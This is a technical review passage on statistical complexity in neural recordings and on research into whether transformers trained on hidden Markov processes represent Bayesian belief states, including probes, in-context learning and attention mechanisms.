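Neuroscientists face the same problem, because neurons respond to the outside world. *The Computational Structure of Spike Trains* illustrates this with simulations in which each millisecond is recorded as a 1 if the neuron spikes, or fires an electrical pulse, and a 0 otherwise. A neuron that fires at random with probability 0.04 in each millisecond has one causal state and a complexity of 0 bits. If it also has to rest for 5 milliseconds after every spike, it has six causal states and a complexity of 1.05 bits, and this structure comes from the neuron itself.

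Another simulated neuron's firing doesn't depend on its own past. Once a second, an outside stimulus raises its firing probability to 0.54, and the probability then falls back over about 50 milliseconds. CSSR found 16 states and a complexity of 0.89 bits. All of this structure comes from the stimulus, but the complexity is similar to that of the neuron with a resting period.

*The Computational Structure of Spike Trains* also measures how strongly a stimulus drives a neuron at each moment. Let λ be the true probability of a spike and λ̂ the probability predicted from the neuron's past spikes alone. The measure is

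ΔH = λ log₂(λ/λ̂) + (1 − λ) log₂((1 − λ)/(1 − λ̂)).

ΔH is zero when past spikes predict the firing correctly. If the stimulus raises λ to 0.54 while the prediction from past spikes is still 0.04, ΔH is about 1.5 bits. Calculating ΔH requires knowing when the stimulus occurs. Because ΔH measures forecast error, it does not give the share of C that the stimulus caused.

The experimental data came from a single neuron in the part of a rat's brain that processes touch from the whiskers. During 90 seconds without stimulation, the neuron's complexity was 1.02 bits, with 14 states after rare ones were removed. During 335 seconds in which experimenters repeatedly moved the whiskers, the complexity was 1.97 bits, with 29 states. Three of these states represented the response to the whisker movements.

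On these figures, complexity nearly doubled, but the external stimulus was at least partly responsible. The longer recording may also have contributed, since CSSR can detect more states with more data, and the analysis of the stimulated neuron used histories of up to 25 milliseconds rather than 21. The stimulus had a weak effect at any one moment. ΔH reached only about 0.02 bits, because the neuron rarely fired even when the whiskers moved.

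### Anaesthesia, meditation and sleep

Other studies have compared the complexity of brain activity in different conditions. In *General anaesthesia reduces complexity and temporal asymmetry of the informational structures*, Muñoz, Leung and colleagues (2019) recorded electrical activity at 15 positions in the brains of 13 fruit flies. They recorded each fly for 18 seconds while it was awake and 18 seconds under the anaesthetic isoflurane. They coded each millisecond as 1 if the voltage was above its median and 0 otherwise, then ran CSSR with maximum histories of 2 to 11 milliseconds.

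Anaesthesia had no significant overall effect on complexity (p = 0.645). With histories of 2 milliseconds, complexity was higher under anaesthesia, but with longer histories it tended to be higher in the waking fly, and this gap widened as the histories grew. At 8 of the 15 positions, complexity was significantly higher in the waking flies for at least one of the longer histories.

The overall dependence on history length is well supported (p = 0.0001), but the results for individual positions are less certain. The researchers made 150 comparisons, one for each position and history length, without correcting for multiple comparisons. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, seven or eight would be expected to appear significant by chance if anaesthesia had no effect. Complexity was also still rising at 11 milliseconds, so the inferred machines had not captured all of the signal's memory. Longer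 histories would have needed more data, because a recording of 18,000 symbols contains on average only about nine examples of each of the 2,048 possible histories of 11 binary symbols.

Muñoz and colleagues also analysed the recordings in reverse. They expected the difference between forward and backward complexity to be larger in waking flies, but it was close to zero in both conditions. However, crypticity summed over both directions appeared larger in waking flies.

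Researchers have studied human electroencephalograms (EEGs), which record electrical activity from the scalp. The pattern of voltages across the scalp tends to hold steady for around a tenth of a second and then switch. Researchers sort these patterns, called microstates, into a few classes, usually four, and label each class with a letter, which turns the recording into a sequence of letters.

*Simulating and Reconstructing Neurodynamics with Epsilon-Automata Applied to Electroencephalography (EEG) Microstate Sequences* (Nehaniv and Antonova, 2017) compares two minutes of mind-wandering in an experienced meditator and a non-meditator. The meditator's machine had 153 causal states and a complexity of 4.52 bits, while the non-meditator's had 43 states and 3.54 bits. With only one person of each kind, this could simply be a difference between individuals. Nehaniv and Antonova report a similar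 tendency in the wider pilot study but say it needs replication.

The measure is limited because two processes can be organised differently and still have the same complexity. Nehaniv and Antonova simulated people with schizophrenia and healthy controls, using simple models built from published frequencies of switches between microstates. The sequence ADCA was more common than ACDA in the patients' model but less common in the controls' model. Yet both models had four causal states and a reported complexity of 2 bits, and their entropy rates differed only in the fourth decimal place.

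von Wegner, Wiemers and colleagues (2023), in *Complexity Measures for EEG Microstate Sequences*, avoided reconstructing the machine by estimating excess entropy, which is a lower bound on statistical complexity. They measured the entropy of blocks of one to six symbols and fitted a straight line to the results. The slope estimates the entropy rate, and the point where the line meets the vertical axis estimates the excess entropy. In 19 healthy people, deeper stages of non-REM sleep had lower entropy rates but higher excess entropy.

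The sleeping brain's signal was therefore less random and more structured by this measure, whereas the anaesthetised flies' signal tended to be less complex. The results don't necessarily conflict, because the species, signals and measures differed. Six EEG symbols cover only 24 milliseconds, less than the typical duration of a microstate, so the excess entropy may largely reflect how long each microstate lasts.

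None of these studies tests the 2004 criterion. They compare experimentally imposed conditions, different people, or natural states such as sleep, and none separates internal from external causes of a difference in complexity. They do show that researchers can estimate complexity from neural recordings, and that the estimates depend heavily on the amount of data and the length of the histories.

### Changes in a language model's weights

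Artificial networks are easier to study over time, because researchers can save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, throughout training. *Neuron-based Multifractal Analysis of Neuron Interaction Dynamics in Large Models* (Xiao, Ping and colleagues, 2024) uses checkpoints to measure what it calls self-organisation in Pythia, a family of openly available language models. It covers models with 14 million to 2.8 billion weights.

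Their method converts weights into distances. A connection with weight w has length 1/|w|, so strongly connected neurons are close together, and routes through several connections carry an extra penalty. The researchers count how many other neurons lie within a radius r of each neuron. If this number grows roughly as r^D, then D is the neuron's fractal dimension. D would be 1 for points spread evenly along a line and 2 for points spread evenly over a flat surface.

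Different neurons can have different dimensions, and a multifractal analysis describes the whole range. Let pᵢ(r) be the fraction of neuron i's neighbours that lie within radius r. For a series of values of q, the researchers calculate

Z(q, r) = Σᵢ pᵢ(r)^q,

where a high q gives more influence to neurons with crowded surroundings. They then find the power τ(q) with which Z grows as r increases. The slope of τ at each q is an exponent α, and a curve called the spectrum shows how common each value of α is. The position of its peak, α₀, measures irregularity, and its width, w, measures how varied the network is. The "degree of emergence" after t training steps combines the two:

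E = [w(t)/w(0)] × log[α₀(0)/α₀(t)].

E starts at zero and becomes positive if α₀ falls, meaning that the network has become more regular. For a given fall in α₀, E is larger if the network has also become more varied.

In models with more than 100 million weights, α₀ fell until about step 35,000 and then levelled off. The spectrum also widened during training. E rose along with scores on several tests of language and reasoning, and after 53,000 steps it was higher in larger models. Xiao and colleagues conclude that E can serve as a proxy for a model's abilities.

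The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. Test scores and E both rise quickly early in training and then level off, so they would be correlated even if they were unrelated. In the model with 14 million weights, α₀ rose instead of falling, and in the one with 31 million it showed no lasting fall. The researchers did not calculate E for these two models, although they would have been a useful test of whether performance can improve without the supposed self-organisation. Scores on two other tests, WSC and LogiQA, fluctuated considerably, which the researchers took as a sign that the tests were of limited use rather than as evidence against E.

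Unlike the 2004 criterion, E depends only on the weights, so it does not measure how much of the past a network must remember to predict. It also does not separate the influence of the training data from that of the network. In one experiment, Xiao and colleagues took BERT, an older language model that had already been trained, and trained it further on a mixture of 20 per cent Wikipedia text and 80 per cent random data. E fell, as did the model's scores on two language tests. This shows that E responds to the data, but the experiment did not start with an untrained network, and the random data were not designed to resemble text.

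Xiao and colleagues mention another measure of emergence in language models, which Chen and co-authors proposed in 2024. It compares reductions in entropy at the level of tokens with reductions at the level of meaning. This also differs from measuring a rise in the memory needed for prediction.

### A possible test on training checkpoints

The 2004 criterion could be applied more directly to a network in training. In one possible experiment, researchers would train a small network on a source of known complexity, such as the Zero-One-Random process. At each checkpoint, they would hold the weights fixed, let the network generate a long sequence by repeatedly drawing a symbol from its own predictions, and estimate the complexity of that sequence. The network would receive no outside input while generating, so the training data would be the only structured input to account for.

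Every estimate would need the same sequence length and the same maximum history. Otherwise complexity could appear to rise just because there was more data, as may have happened with the rat neuron. The estimates would also need error bars. *Discrete Information Dynamics with Confidence via the Computational Mechanics Bootstrap* shows how to calculate them by using an inferred epsilon-machine to find the range of values consistent with the data.

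Another difficulty is that C counts every difference between forecasts, however small. A coin that someone turns over with probability 0.499 has a complexity of 1 bit, while one turned over with probability 0.5 has none. An untrained network's forecasts may depend very slightly on the past, so a long enough sequence could give it a high complexity before it has learned anything. Reporting excess entropy as well would help. For the coin with probability 0.499, it is about three millionths of a bit, which shows that the coin's 1 bit of memory has almost no predictive value.

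Applying the criterion to a network's internal activity would be harder. The cells of an automaton all follow the same rule, but the units of a network have different weights, so researchers cannot treat them as samples of the same process. Light cones would also be less useful, because every unit in a fully connected recurrent network can influence every other in a single step, and attention can connect a position in a transformer to all earlier ones.

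Wieck-Sosa and Shalizi's method for estimating predictive states could help, because it accepts continuous values and gives states that researchers can compare between checkpoints. But specifying a continuous state exactly can take infinitely many bits, so researchers would have to choose a level of precision or compare the number of dimensions instead.

To investigate what causes a rise, the researchers would retrain the network from the same initial weights on several kinds of noise. One would preserve the frequencies of single symbols, another those of pairs, another those of triples, and so on. Plotting ΔC against the length of the preserved strings would be more informative than using one kind of noise and attributing a single share of the rise to the input. They would also vary the network's design and initial weights while keeping the data the same.

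The final complexity of the sequences a network generates would show little about the network's own contribution. Any network that learns the Zero-One-Random process perfectly must finish at 1.585 bits, whatever its design. Differences between designs would have to appear earlier in training. One network might first learn the frequencies of pairs and pass through a complexity of 1 bit, while another might move directly from 0 to 1.585 bits.

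## Do transformers represent the beliefs that optimal prediction requires?

A belief state determines the probabilities of every future sequence, so a predictor that tracks it can discard the past tokens. Shai and colleagues therefore proposed that a transformer trained on sequences from a hidden Markov model would learn to represent belief states in its residual stream. The transformer is trained only on the tokens, without access to the Markov model's hidden states.

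For recurrent networks, the proposal follows from the earlier result about predictors that carry a summary forward, but for transformers it is a hypothesis that needs testing. A transformer can look back at all the earlier tokens from every position, so it could leave out a distinction at one position and compute it later, when a prediction depends on it.

### A process with a fractal set of beliefs

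The main test used the Mess3 process, which has three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. At each step, the generator stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the token that matches its new state with probability 0.85 and each of the other tokens with probability 0.075. For example, it moves from the second state to the first and emits A with probability 0.05 × 0.85 = 0.0425.

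An observer starts with the belief (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). After one A, the update rule gives (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). A second A gives about (0.975, 0.013, 0.013), but a B in its place gives (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). The observer never becomes certain of the state, so the belief keeps changing however long the sequence is.

The three probabilities add up to 1, so every belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. Each token has its own rule for moving the points, which squeezes the triangle into a smaller, distorted copy nearer the matching corner. After one token there are three such copies, after two there are nine, and so on. The result is a fractal, a pattern whose parts resemble the whole at ever smaller scales. In Filan's interview *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics*, Riechers likewise explains that a fractal arises from repeating a simple rule, which here is Bayesian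 updating.

*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) explains that beliefs close together in the triangle give similar forecasts, because the probability of any future is a weighted sum of the entries in the belief.

### The probe and its controls

Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on Mess3 sequences. It had four layers, one attention head in each, a residual stream of 64 numbers and a window of ten tokens. They then ran every possible input through it and recorded the residual stream, a, at each position. For every input they also knew the correct belief, b, so they could look for a matrix W and a vector c that made

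b ≈ Wa + c

as accurate as possible, by minimising the squared error. A fitted map of this kind is a linear probe. This one had only 195 adjustable numbers, while there are 59,049 different ten-token inputs.

The probe recovered the fractal from the final layer with a mean squared error of about 0.0004, or a typical error of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The fine detail was noisy, but the overall pattern was clear.

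A probe with many inputs might reproduce the fractal by chance, so the researchers ran three checks. They fitted the probe at different points in training and found that the fractal emerged gradually, with the probe's error falling as the network's predictions improved. They also fitted it on 20 per cent of the inputs and tested it on the other 80 per cent, and the error hardly changed. Finally, they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs. The target was still the fractal, but the probe now placed every point at the centre of the triangle, which is the best guess when the activations contain no information about the target. They repeated the split and the shuffle 1,000 times each.

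These checks make it very unlikely that the fractal is an artefact of the fitting. They do not show that the network represents more than its next-token prediction, because in Mess3 the next-token probabilities determine the belief exactly. The probability that the next token is A is 0.114 + 0.659 × (the probability of the first state), and similar formulas hold for B and C.

### Distinctions that the next token does not need

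The random-random-XOR process separates beliefs from next-token predictions. It emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they are the same, and then starts again. No two symbols are correlated, so the structure appears only in groups of three or more. The generator has five states, and an observer can pass through 36 different beliefs.

Suppose an observer knows that a new group is about to begin. The first bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and so is the second, whatever the first was. The next-token forecast is therefore the same before the group starts, after a first bit of 0 and after a first bit of 1. But the first bit determines whether the next two bits will be identical (if it is 0) or different (if it is 1).

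Shai and colleagues could not recover the belief geometry from any single layer, including the last, of a transformer trained on this process, but they could recover it by joining the vectors from all the layers. They then compared distances between pairs of beliefs. Distances between the true beliefs explained 95 per cent of the variation in the distances within the transformer's representation (R² = 0.95), while distances between the next-token forecasts explained only 31 per cent.

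A transformer's design helps explain where the information was. Later positions use the vectors that enter each layer at earlier positions, but not the output of the last layer. That output is used only to predict the next token, so the network can drop any distinction that doesn't affect this prediction. In earlier layers, the same distinction may help prediction at later positions, and training adjusts those layers to reduce the loss at those positions too.

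This is the best evidence in the 2024 work that a transformer represents information about the more distant future. It is less secure than the Mess3 result in one respect, because the joined vector contains at least 256 numbers for only 2,046 binary strings of up to ten symbols, and the split and shuffle checks were done only for Mess3. Some of the distinctions are also easy to recover because the early layers contain the current symbol.

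### Is the fractal surprising?

When the researchers first presented the work online, some readers objected that any good Bayesian predictor of Mess3 must contain this geometry, because Bayes' rule and the choice of process determine the fractal. Finding it in a network would then show only that a linear probe can recover the probabilities of the hidden states, a much less striking claim.

One reader suspected that the fractal came mostly from how the data was displayed. Shai replied that the method was ordinary linear regression from the 64 numbers to the beliefs, with no further processing. The researchers had chosen Mess3 because its fractal was a prediction that the experiment could easily have contradicted. In *Why Would Belief-States Have A Fractal Structure, And Why Would That Matter*, John Wentworth and David Lorell report that Wentworth at first misunderstood the result and that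 his exchange with Shai convinced him that it was interesting.

The objection is correct that the fractal shape adds no further evidence, since it follows automatically once the probabilities are linearly readable. But linear readability is itself a finding. Rick Goldstein set a transformer's weights by hand so that it predicted the random-random-XOR process perfectly, and its beliefs were not linearly readable. Shai and colleagues cite this as proof that good prediction doesn't require the format they found. In Mess3, too, the network's output layer calculates the logarithms of the next-token probabilities, up to a constant, as weighted sums of the entries in its input vector, so accurate output does not guarantee that the probabilities themselves are weighted sums of those entries.

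A linear probe shows that information is present and easy to extract. It can't show whether the network uses that information, because researchers fit the probe separately from the network, and later layers may not use the same directions. To test this, researchers could change the residual stream so that the probe decodes a different belief, then check whether the predictions change as Bayes' rule requires. Shai and colleagues did not do this, and they did not know whether their transformers contained a mechanism for Bayesian updating. Riechers points out in the interview that the fractal shows the beliefs but not the steps between them. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues later studied how attention could build up the geometry in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (2025).

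### Beliefs that are not probabilities of hidden states

The triangle in Mess3 has corners because the hidden states are mutually exclusive, so being certain of one rules out the others. Simplex, the research organisation that Shai and Riechers founded, came to regard mutual exclusivity as an unnecessary restriction on networks, whose activations can take almost any numerical value.

In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) keep the same update rule but allow negative entries in the belief and the matrices, provided only that no sequence gets a negative probability. Some of these generalised models describe repeated measurements of a quantum system. Others, which they call post-quantum, do not correspond to any quantum system of finite size. Both kinds can be far more compact than ordinary models.

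Their quantum example is the Bloch Walk, which produces sequences of four tokens. A single qubit, the basic unit of quantum memory, can generate it, but a hidden Markov model would need infinitely many states. A belief is a point (x, z) in a disc of radius 1. Under the settings in the experiment, the next-token probabilities are

P(0) = ¼ + 0.069z, P(1) = ¼ − 0.069z,

P(2) = ¼ + 0.069x, P(3) = ¼ − 0.069x.

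The observer starts at the centre, where all four tokens are equally likely. Seeing a 0 moves the belief to z = 0.27, which raises the probability of another 0 from 0.25 to about 0.27. The data and the networks are ordinary, and only the mathematics of the belief comes from quantum theory.

The researchers trained transformers and three types of recurrent network on Mess3, the Bloch Walk and a post-quantum example called the Moon process. They probed each network's layers together and compared the angles between the recovered beliefs with the angles between the correct beliefs. For transformers and long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), R² was between 0.99 and 1.00 on all three processes. When they tried to recover the beliefs of a conventional model that remembers only the last three tokens, R² was 0.42 to 0.56 for the Bloch Walk and 0.36 for the Moon process. Networks with random weights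 gave poor fits, so the geometry came from training rather than the architecture or the probe.

The networks can therefore predict these processes without a list of hidden states, but it is less clear that they represent more than the next prediction. The objection to the Mess3 result is even stronger for the Bloch Walk. The formulas show that its next-token probabilities determine x and z. The difference between the logarithms of P(0) and P(1) is also almost exactly proportional to z, and a transformer's output layer calculates that difference as a weighted sum. Any transformer that predicts the Bloch Walk accurately must therefore have a nearly linear copy of the belief in its final layer.

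The work is not evidence that neural networks could replace quantum computers. Representing a quantum memory with d dimensions can take d² ordinary numbers, and each extra qubit doubles d. Ten qubits can therefore require about a million numbers, and adding more qubits soon makes the requirement impossible to meet.

### Inferring the source from the context

Language models can often learn a task from a few examples in the prompt while their weights stay fixed, an ability called in-context learning. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) derives a basic form of this ability from the training objective.

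Training loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true ones at every position. For a stationary process, the true uncertainty about the next token cannot increase on average as the context grows, because a predictor could ignore the extra tokens. If the extra tokens are informative, a model with the lowest possible loss predicts better on average late in a sequence than early in it.

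The total improvement is a quantity that computational mechanics already measures. Over L tokens, the lowest possible total loss is

Lh + E_L,

where h is the entropy rate and E_L approaches the excess entropy as L grows. For the coin that someone turns over with probability 0.1, the whole excess entropy of 0.53 bits is extra loss on the first symbol.

When the data come from many sources and each sequence comes from only one of them, the belief state has to cover both which source is active and what state that source is in. Physicists call such data non-ergodic. Internet text is an example, since a document might be a novel, a forum post or a computer program.

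Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues tested this with N biased coins, with probabilities of heads of 1/(N+1), 2/(N+1) and so on up to N/(N+1). Each training sequence contains the tosses of one coin. When N is 29, the fifteenth coin is fair. Suppose a trained network receives tosses of this coin. Before the first toss, it should give heads a probability of ½, and its loss is 1 bit, the best possible for a fair coin. If the first toss is heads, coins biased towards heads become more likely, and the forecast for another head rises to 0.66. The expected loss on the second toss therefore rises to 1.07 bits. It peaks at about 1.09 bits after three tosses, then falls back towards 1 as evidence that the coin is fair accumulates.

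The transformers' loss showed the same temporary rise. An ideal predictor's loss should also rise, because its predictions must allow for the possibility that this fair coin is biased. Averaged over all 29 coins, the loss falls as the context grows. The rise also depends on the other coins in the training data. With only three coins, the expected loss after one toss would be 1.02 bits instead of 1.07.

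When there are very many coins, the average loss after ℓ tosses exceeds its final value by about 1/(2ℓ) nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Language models' loss shows a similar power-law decline as context grows, but nested grammatical structure can also produce one, so we can't infer the cause from the similarity.

Another experiment used two kinds of artificial text, one about "Mr. Wonka" and the other about "Mr. Dursley". A reader cannot know which name will follow the first "Mr.", but can predict every later one. Transformers learned to do this, and their loss during training showed a bump like the one researchers associate with the formation of induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. A gated recurrent unit (GRU) network has no attention heads but showed the same transition, so the transition does not depend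 on attention.

The theory covers only contexts that resemble the training data. The researchers expect the architecture to matter more for tasks unlike anything the model was trained on.

### Do other architectures represent the same beliefs?

The argument from optimal prediction applies to any network, and evidence from networks trained on a single fixed process supports this. Riechers, Elliott and Shai found much the same belief geometry in transformers, LSTMs, GRUs and simple recurrent networks.

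Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, set a harder task. Every sequence came from a new hidden Markov model with five states and five symbols, and began with a description of that model's probabilities. The networks had to apply this description to the symbols that followed. They compared the uncertainty in the networks' predictions with the exact Bayesian value. They also tested the networks on a recall task, which presented 16 pairs of items and then asked for the partner of a given item.

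| Architecture | Average error on new hidden Markov models (bits) | Recall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| Network without attention or recurrence | 0.40 | Not reported |

Mamba is a state-space model. Like a recurrent network, it carries a state from step to step, but the current input controls how much of that state it keeps and what it adds. It did best on the hidden Markov models, and its final layer formed five clusters, one for each hidden state. The LSTM did no better than a network with neither attention nor recurrence.

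LSTMs trained on Mess3 represented the beliefs accurately, even though its hidden state changes. Agarwal and colleagues therefore generalise too far when they conclude that LSTMs can accumulate evidence about something fixed but cannot carry a belief forward when the hidden state changes. Mess3's transition probabilities never change, so training can build them into the weights. The harder task requires a network to take new probabilities from its input and use them at every step, which the LSTM did not learn to do in 100,000 training steps.

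The ranking of the two successful architectures is also uncertain, because the small gap between Mamba and the transformer in the table could easily result from differences in tuning. Agarwal and colleagues tuned another transformer for the same task. Its error was 0.000075 bits on sequences of the training length, about 650 times lower than that of the transformer in the table, and 0.029 bits on sequences two and a half times as long.

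### From artificial processes towards text

The 2024 experiments used processes with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens, whereas a language model's vocabulary may have more than 50,000 tokens. Shai and colleagues expect that a full belief about language would need more dimensions than the residual stream has, so a network could represent it only in compressed form. Nobody can calculate the correct belief for real text, so a probe has no target to fit.

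*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) avoids the second problem by adding a known hidden variable to realistic text. A language model wrote the text while Jerpelea pushed its internal activations in one of eight directions, arranged in a ring. The active direction usually stayed the same from one token to the next, but occasionally switched to a neighbour. Jerpelea then trained a new transformer on the text alone and used a linear probe to look for the correct beliefs about the active direction. The probe reached an R² of 0.49, compared with 0.41 on the same documents for a control transformer trained on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven. Most of the score therefore reflects recognising the current direction from the words it influences, and Jerpelea attributes the remaining 0.08 to knowledge of which directions can follow one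 another.

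## How does a transformer compute and store these beliefs?

In Bayesian updating, the belief after each token depends on the belief after the previous one. A recurrent network can compute these beliefs one token at a time, but a transformer layer processes every position at once, so the ninth position's updated belief isn't ready when the layer needs it to compute the tenth. A stack of layers could pass a belief along by one position per layer, but a four-layer network has too few layers to do this across a ten-token window.

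*Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) examines how small transformers trained on Mess3 get around this problem. In this account, attention adds up one contribution from each token to form an approximate belief, which the rest of the layer then corrects.

### Turning a chain into a sum

For each position s, an attention head calculates a value vector vₛ, which is the information that other positions can receive from s. For each later position d, it also calculates a weight A(d,s), which sets how much d takes from s. The head then adds

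Σₛ A(d,s) vₛ

to the residual stream at position d, where the sum covers d itself and all earlier positions. The weights are never negative, and the weights for each d add up to 1.

In the first layer, the vector at each position reflects only the token there and its place in the sequence. The value vector for one token therefore can't depend on any other token. Piotrowski and colleagues worked out what kind of belief a head could build under this restriction. It starts from the stationary belief π, which is the long-run probability of each hidden state, or (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) for Mess3. Each token zₛ then contributes a correction, equal to the change in the belief about the present state S_d that would result from knowing that token and nothing else:

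belief at d ≈ π + Σₛ [P(S_d | zₛ) − π].

The researchers call this constrained belief updating.

The size of each correction depends on how long ago the token appeared. Let x be the probability that Mess3 moves from its current state to each of the other two. In one of the main experiments x was 0.15, so the generator stayed in its current state with probability 0.7. It emitted the matching token with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.2. An A on its own changes the belief about the state at that moment to (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), which is a correction of (0.267, −0.133, −0.133). By the next step the generator may have moved, so the A is less informative about the new state. The first entry of the correction becomes

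0.7 × 0.267 − 0.15 × 0.133 − 0.15 × 0.133 = 0.147,

which is 0.55 times its previous value. The other two entries shrink by the same factor.

This factor is an eigenvalue of the transition matrix T, which contains the probabilities of moving between hidden states. Multiplying by T leaves π unchanged, so one eigenvalue is 1. T multiplies any vector whose entries sum to zero by the other eigenvalue, 1 − 3x. Every correction is such a vector, because it is the difference between two probability distributions. A token's influence after n steps is therefore (1 − 3x)ⁿ times its original size. With x = 0.15, that is 0.55 after one step, 0.30 after two, 0.17 after three and 0.09 after four. Other processes can have several eigenvalues besides 1, and a correction then splits into parts that fade at different rates.

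The same calculation can be written as a step-by-step rule. If r is the old constrained belief and c is the correction for the new token, the new belief is π + c + 0.55(r − π). Each step only shrinks the old belief's difference from π and adds a correction, so all the steps can be combined into one weighted sum, the operation attention performs. Bayesian updates can't be combined this way because each token's effect depends on what the observer already believes.

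The drawback of the simplification is clear when the same token keeps appearing. The table gives the probability of the first state after a run of As, calculated from the two rules with x = 0.15.

| Tokens seen | Constrained update | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| AA | 0.747 | 0.735 |
| AAA | 0.827 | 0.788 |
| A very long run of As | 0.926 | 0.818 |

Under Bayes' rule, an A has less effect if the observer already expected it, but the constrained update gives every A the same initial weight. The resulting sum can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, so it isn't always a valid probability. For the version of Mess3 in the 2024 probing experiment, which stays in the same state for longer and has more informative tokens, two As in a row would give the first state a "probability" of 1.29.

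(In the main text of the paper, the formula normalises each row of a matrix separately. With these settings, that makes each correction about 29 per cent smaller than the conditional probability implies, but its direction and rate of decay are the same.)

### What the trained networks do

Piotrowski and colleagues trained a separate one-layer transformer, with a residual stream of 64 numbers, for each setting of Mess3's probabilities. They recorded the activations for every possible sequence of up to ten tokens, after attention and again after the multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of the layer that processes each position separately.

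If a head carries out the constrained update, each extra step of distance should multiply the attention weight by 0.55, whichever tokens are involved. All value vectors for the same token should be parallel, and the three tokens' directions should form a triangle. Because only the product of weight and value vector matters, positions that receive larger weights should have shorter value vectors. The embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens before attention, should be parallel to the value vectors.

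The network trained with x = 0.15 met nearly all these conditions. For example, its second position gave an unusually large weight to the first, and the value vectors at the first position were correspondingly short. The one exception, which the researchers can't explain, was that the embeddings at the first two positions lay along the predicted line but pointed in the opposite direction.

The researchers noticed the exponential decay before they derived the full theory, so the theory explains the decay after the fact. The relations between weights, value vectors and embeddings are better evidence because they follow from the theory without further fitting. The match was closest when the probability of the matching token was between 0.2 and 0.6, and it gradually worsened outside that range.

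A more demanding test used values of x above ⅓, which make the eigenvalue negative. With x = 0.5, the generator never stays in the same state, and the eigenvalue is −0.5. An A then makes the first state more likely now, less likely at the next step, and slightly more likely again at the step after that. A single head can't reproduce this alternation because its attention weights can't be negative. Two heads can, if their value vectors point in opposite directions and one attends to even distances while the other attends to odd ones. One-head networks predicted these processes poorly and recovered an incomplete belief geometry. Two-head networks learned the expected arrangement, and their geometry closely matched the correct one. The theory therefore correctly predicted, from the transition matrix alone, that one head would be too few.

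After attention, the activations form a fractal that differs from the one Bayes' rule produces. Under the constrained update, each new token shrinks the whole set of points by a factor of 0.55 and shifts it in one of three directions, so the fractal consists of undistorted copies of itself. Bayes' rule distorts the copies. The MLP converts the first fractal into the second by stretching some regions and compressing others. For a long run of As, it lowers 0.926 to 0.818. The MLP has no access to other positions, so it can make this correction only because the sum from attention still has different values for different beliefs. The researchers have not worked out the exact form of the mapping.

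These results add the steps missing from the original probing work, at least for Mess3. But the constrained update can't be the whole explanation for every process. In the random-random-XOR process, no two symbols are correlated, so an earlier bit has no effect, on its own, on the belief about the present state. Its correction is multiplied by an eigenvalue of 0 at the first step. A layer that followed the constrained update exactly would therefore get no information from earlier tokens, yet trained transformers do represent the beliefs for this process. They must combine tokens before computing what those tokens imply about the state, which is possible once a second layer can use the results of the first. The published version of Piotrowski and colleagues' paper extends the analysis to networks with several layers and describes later layers as refining the first layer's constrained beliefs.

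Training also fixes the rate of decay in these networks. In the harder task that Agarwal and colleagues set, each sequence has its own transition probabilities, so no fixed rate would be right for every sequence. The transformers that solved this task must therefore use the context to set how quickly they discount old evidence.

### Storing beliefs about several things at once

Mess3 has one hidden state with three possible values, but a reader of ordinary text can be uncertain about many things at once, such as a document's topic and the structure of an unfinished sentence. *Transformers learn factored representations* examines how a network might store beliefs about a source made of several parts, or factors, that run in parallel.

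The simplest case uses two copies of the earlier generator, which has hidden states A and B. Each copy always emits 1 from A and emits 0 or 1 with equal probability from B. Each token combines the two copies' outputs, so there are four possible tokens, for 00, 01, 10 and 11. The network receives only the token's number, which doesn't show that the token has two components.

A transformer could store a belief about this source in two natural ways. A joint representation gives a probability to each combination of states (AA, AB, BA and BB). These four probabilities add up to 1, so the representation has three dimensions. A factored representation stores only the probability that the first generator is in A and the probability that the second is in A, in two separate dimensions. If the two states are independent given the tokens so far, multiplying the generators' individual state probabilities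 recovers all four joint probabilities.

If the generators are not independent, the factored representation discards information. Suppose the observer knows that the generators are in the same state but not which one, so AA and BB each have a probability of ½. The factored representation is (½, ½), the same as if all four combinations were equally likely. But the chance that the next token is 00 is ⅛ in the first case and 1/16 in the second.

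The condition for a lossless factored representation is called conditional independence. For each token z, the matrix that updates the belief must be a product of one matrix for each factor:

T⁽ᶻ⁾ = T₁⁽ᶻ⁾ ⊗ T₂⁽ᶻ⁾ ⊗ … ⊗ T_N⁽ᶻ⁾.

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every entry of one matrix by every entry of the next, as when combining the probabilities of independent events. If the initial belief is also a product, it stays a product after every token, and an observer can update the belief about each factor separately. The condition still allows one factor to influence another, as long as the influence passes through something the observer can see. For example, the first generator's output could change the second generator's probabilities, because the token reveals that output.

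The number of dimensions saved by factoring grows very quickly with the number of factors. For N factors with three states each, a joint representation needs 3ᴺ − 1 dimensions and a factored one needs 2N. With 20 factors, the joint representation needs about 3.5 billion dimensions and the factored one needs 40.

### Five factors and 433 tokens

The experiments combined three Mess3 processes, each with three possible outputs, and two Bloch Walks, each with four. The 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 combinations of outputs and a start-of-sequence marker made a vocabulary of 433 tokens. Each factor has a three-dimensional hidden state, so the joint representation would vary in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions and the factored one in 5 × 2 = 10.

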